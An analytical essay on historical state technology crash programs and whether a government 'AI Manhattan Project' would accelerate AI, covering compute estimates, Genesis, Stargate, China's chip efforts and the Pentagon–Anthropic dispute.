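Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and designed special machines to do this with many processors at once.

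The machines worked, but few people wanted them. By 1992 ordinary workstations were so fast and cheap that special hardware offered little advantage, and writing down the world's knowledge as rules had proved much harder than expected. The project had spent over 50 billion yen, about $400 million, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in response to American officials' fears that Japan would take over the computer industry. It spent about $1 billion on the program over a decade. DARPA promised the armed forces a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. These depended on machine vision and reasoning that nobody had yet invented, and DARPA set its schedule on the assumption that they would be invented on time. The vehicle followed a road near Denver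 at low speed. DARPA cut the program back during the second AI winter.

One result of the initiative came in 1989, when a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer a van that DARPA had paid for. But neither program seems to have brought modern AI noticeably closer. More money would hardly have helped, because Cray's fastest supercomputer of 1985 would have needed more than 300 million years to do the computing that went into training GPT-4.

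The Fifth Generation project also made the mistake of committing to one approach at the start, so when that approach disappointed, there was no second team to take over. The Manhattan Project avoided this mistake.

### Why people remember the successes

Advocates of a new crash program nearly always mention the Manhattan Project and Apollo. In January 1971 President Nixon asked for the same kind of effort against cancer, which is still the second most common cause of death in the United States more than half a century later. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service compared the two programs with federal energy research because some policymakers wanted a similar effort for energy. From 1975 to 1980 the government had already spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy technology in 2008 dollars, as much as it had spent annually on Apollo, without producing a cheap replacement for oil.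 A federal corporation for making synthetic fuel closed in 1986, after oil prices fell.

| Program | Share of GDP per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | 0.4% at its peak | First bomb, perhaps 5 to 10 years sooner |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | 0.4% at its peak | Moon landing, at least several years sooner |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Just under 0.1% | Mass supply of vaccines, perhaps 6 to 12 months sooner |
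| US energy research, 1975–1980 | 0.1% at its peak | No replacement for oil |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | About 0.001% on average | Machines that few people wanted |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | About 0.002% on average | Few of the promised military systems |

People leave out the failed attempts to build an atomic bomb and land on the Moon. Germany's nuclear program didn't produce a bomb, and the Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights. Someone who studies only the successes will conclude that a deadline and enough money are sufficient. Neither the table nor AI Impacts' list of abandoned technologies can give a success rate, though, because somebody chose the examples in both.

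The table also doesn't show that a large AI program would fail. As a share of the economy, each of the two AI programs cost less than 1 percent of what Apollo did at its peak, so they were crash programs mainly in ambition. They do suggest that a deadline helps little until researchers know roughly what to build.

The Congressional Research Service points to two other ways the Manhattan Project and Apollo differed from energy research. Each had a single goal that anyone could check, and the government was the only customer, whereas energy research had to produce something cheap and clean that the public would buy. AI has a much firmer technical basis today than it did in 1983, since companies know that more compute and better training produce more capable models. But there is no agreed test for AGI, and AI's customers are mostly private.

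### The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. It asked the Pentagon to give the project priority, but did not propose a budget or say which methods to fund.

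Congress has not created such a program, but the comparison has persisted. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) cites his remark in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and argues that nuclear analogies are steering policy off course and that the government needs more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

### Genesis and Stargate

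The Trump administration compares its Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department has led the mission since November 2025, and it is supposed to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). By October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

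About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. OpenAI alone spends that much in about five weeks. Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis. The program's director, Darío Gil, said it was "limited by funding" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also denied reports that his office is taking money for Genesis from other research. Genesis may well help scientists, but it should hardly affect AI timelines, because it applies AI to their work instead of trying to build the most capable model.

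Stargate is closer to the frontier, but it isn't a government program. OpenAI announced it at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan to build data centers with Oracle and SoftBank. Builders had started clearing land for its first site, in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings at the Abilene site were working by November 1, 2026, with chips equal to about 1.02 million H100s. The site has 824 megawatts of computing equipment and cost $31.2 billion. OpenAI says it has secured the 10 gigawatts it had planned for 2029, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI is framing compute as the central infrastructure problem*, but most of that capacity doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed seven American sites in April and projected that their combined capacity would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029.

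The government has helped Stargate mainly by not obstructing it. In November, Texas allowed OpenAI's partners to install 620 gas engines, with 2.6 gigawatts of capacity, at a second site (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Even with its own power plants, Stargate has been slower and more expensive than its competitors' projects, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

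### China's state programs

China's government has said since 2017 that it wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its money has gone mostly into chips. The third round of the national chip fund, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), almost four times all private investment in Chinese AI in 2025. A plan from August 2025 set targets for how widely the country should use AI by 2027 and 2030.

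The nearest thing to a crash program is China's effort to build its own machine for printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light, because export controls prevent it from buying one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. This effort resembles the Manhattan Project more than anything in American AI does, because the goal is clear and another country has already shown that it is possible.

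China has not announced a state project to build AGI like the one the American commission wanted. Its best models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. If the chip program works, it will matter for forecasts that put advanced AI in the 2030s, but it can do little for a milestone due in 2027.

### How large a training run a state could fund

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They assumed that the government would have strong political support, pool private companies' compute into one project and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did.

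The first calculation starts with NASA's whole budget at Apollo's peak, which was about 0.8 percent of GDP. The same share of GDP would have been $244 billion in 2025.

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80 percent of it goes on hardware.
2. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second at first, and 30 percent more each year. Over three years, this gives the buying power of 3.99 years of spending at 2025 prices.
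3. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and do useful work 40 percent of the time.
4. Training with less precise numbers doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

Their second calculation assumes that Nvidia's sales keep growing. The United States would then have chips equal to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, and a project that used all of them could do somewhat more. Berg and Ho thought this would put training compute about two years ahead of schedule. About one of those years would come just from putting the chips under one organization, which would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five.

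Berg and Ho expected the chips to need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants that the industry already planned for 2027. That estimate now looks too low. The Abilene site has about a 26th as many chips and 824 megawatts of equipment, so at that ratio 27 million H100s would need about 22 gigawatts. Newer chips will do more per watt, but Berg and Ho assumed that a chip doing useful work 40 percent of the time needs only 40 percent of its power, and a site must be able to supply peak power.

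Spending on the scale of a crash program is no longer unusual either. The largest cloud companies expect $777 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, over three times what Berg and Ho's project would spend in a year. That is about 2.4 percent of American GDP, or six times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, though some of it pays for warehouses and some for data centers abroad.

Private companies still have much less compute in any one place. Under the same assumptions, a 100-day run using every chip at Abilene would come to about 7 × 10^27 operations, roughly 330 times GPT-4's. If runs grew fivefold a year from there, they would reach 2 × 10^29 around the end of 2028, a year later than the national project. Private spending has therefore probably achieved about half of the two-year gain already, and the other half comes from pooling compute. A project that began today would also have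 trouble finishing by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho warn that companies have to test each increase in scale with smaller runs, which take time regardless of funding.

### What a state could add

More government money would do little to speed up AI now. A program as large as the Manhattan Project, relative to the economy, would cost about $125 billion a year, or 16 percent of what the cloud companies are spending. If all of it bought chips, compute would be about a month ahead of where it would otherwise be. But chip factories are already busy, so much of the money would only raise chip prices. The money would matter more in an investment bust. In the earlier example, where spending stays flat until the end of 2028, companies would spend $1 trillion less that year than they otherwise would, and $125 billion would replace an eighth of the shortfall.

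A government can do more about power and permits. It could build on federal land, where a town's ban on data centers would not apply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government put its orders for turbines and transformers ahead of everyone else's. These measures would be most useful after 2027, when companies may have trouble finding sites. The government could also guarantee to buy a product before anyone has built it, as it did with vaccines. AI companies already have more customers than they can serve, so a guarantee would matter only for uses with no commercial market, such as some military ones.

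Pooling chips is the one thing that only a state could do quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Merging the three would therefore leave most chips outside the pool, and a larger pool would have to take computing from businesses that rent it. Under Gan's equations, a company with 4.5 times the compute would get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts in about 11 months instead of 18, a one-time gain of seven months.

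The gain would also be easy to lose. In the same equations, it disappears if the reorganization makes researchers a little over half as productive, or if setting up the project stops research for almost a year.

### What it could cost

Secrecy is the most likely reason researchers would become less productive. A secret project would need staff with security clearances, which normally go only to citizens. By one count in 2022, 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. The Manhattan Project was more flexible. Fermi ran the first reactor while still a citizen of Italy, which was at war with the United States. But the government's June 2026 order, which kept Anthropic's own foreign employees away from the company's best models, suggests officials would be stricter today.

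Others might refuse to take part. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. A researcher who leaves a national project can't easily be replaced and may go to a rival abroad.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how quickly the government and a leading company can fall out. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to let its model, Claude, be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused on the second day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump told agencies to stop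 working with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had acted to make an example of the company and had no real reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel Pentagon designation made under a different law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law was meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own limits.

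Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to do so. As of late November, the company was still shut out of Pentagon contracts.

The dispute has not visibly slowed Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. It matters for timelines because of how it would affect a national project. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add new "red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A project without Anthropic would lack the company whose model independent testers ranked first in November. A project that took over Anthropic by force would face legal challenges in the same courts, and probably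 many resignations.

Supporters of a national project could reply that companies and officials would settle such quarrels in an emergency, as they did in 1942. That is plausible, but the project would then depend on a war or a similar shock, and a war over Taiwan would cut off many of the chips it needed. There is perhaps a one in twenty chance that a federal project will pool the leading companies' chips before the end of 2028. If it succeeded, a milestone that was still two or three years away might arrive six months to a year sooner. The project would come too late to help produce a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since Genesis has spent a year trying to get a budget from Congress and the Manhattan Project took 11 months to go from tentative to final approval.
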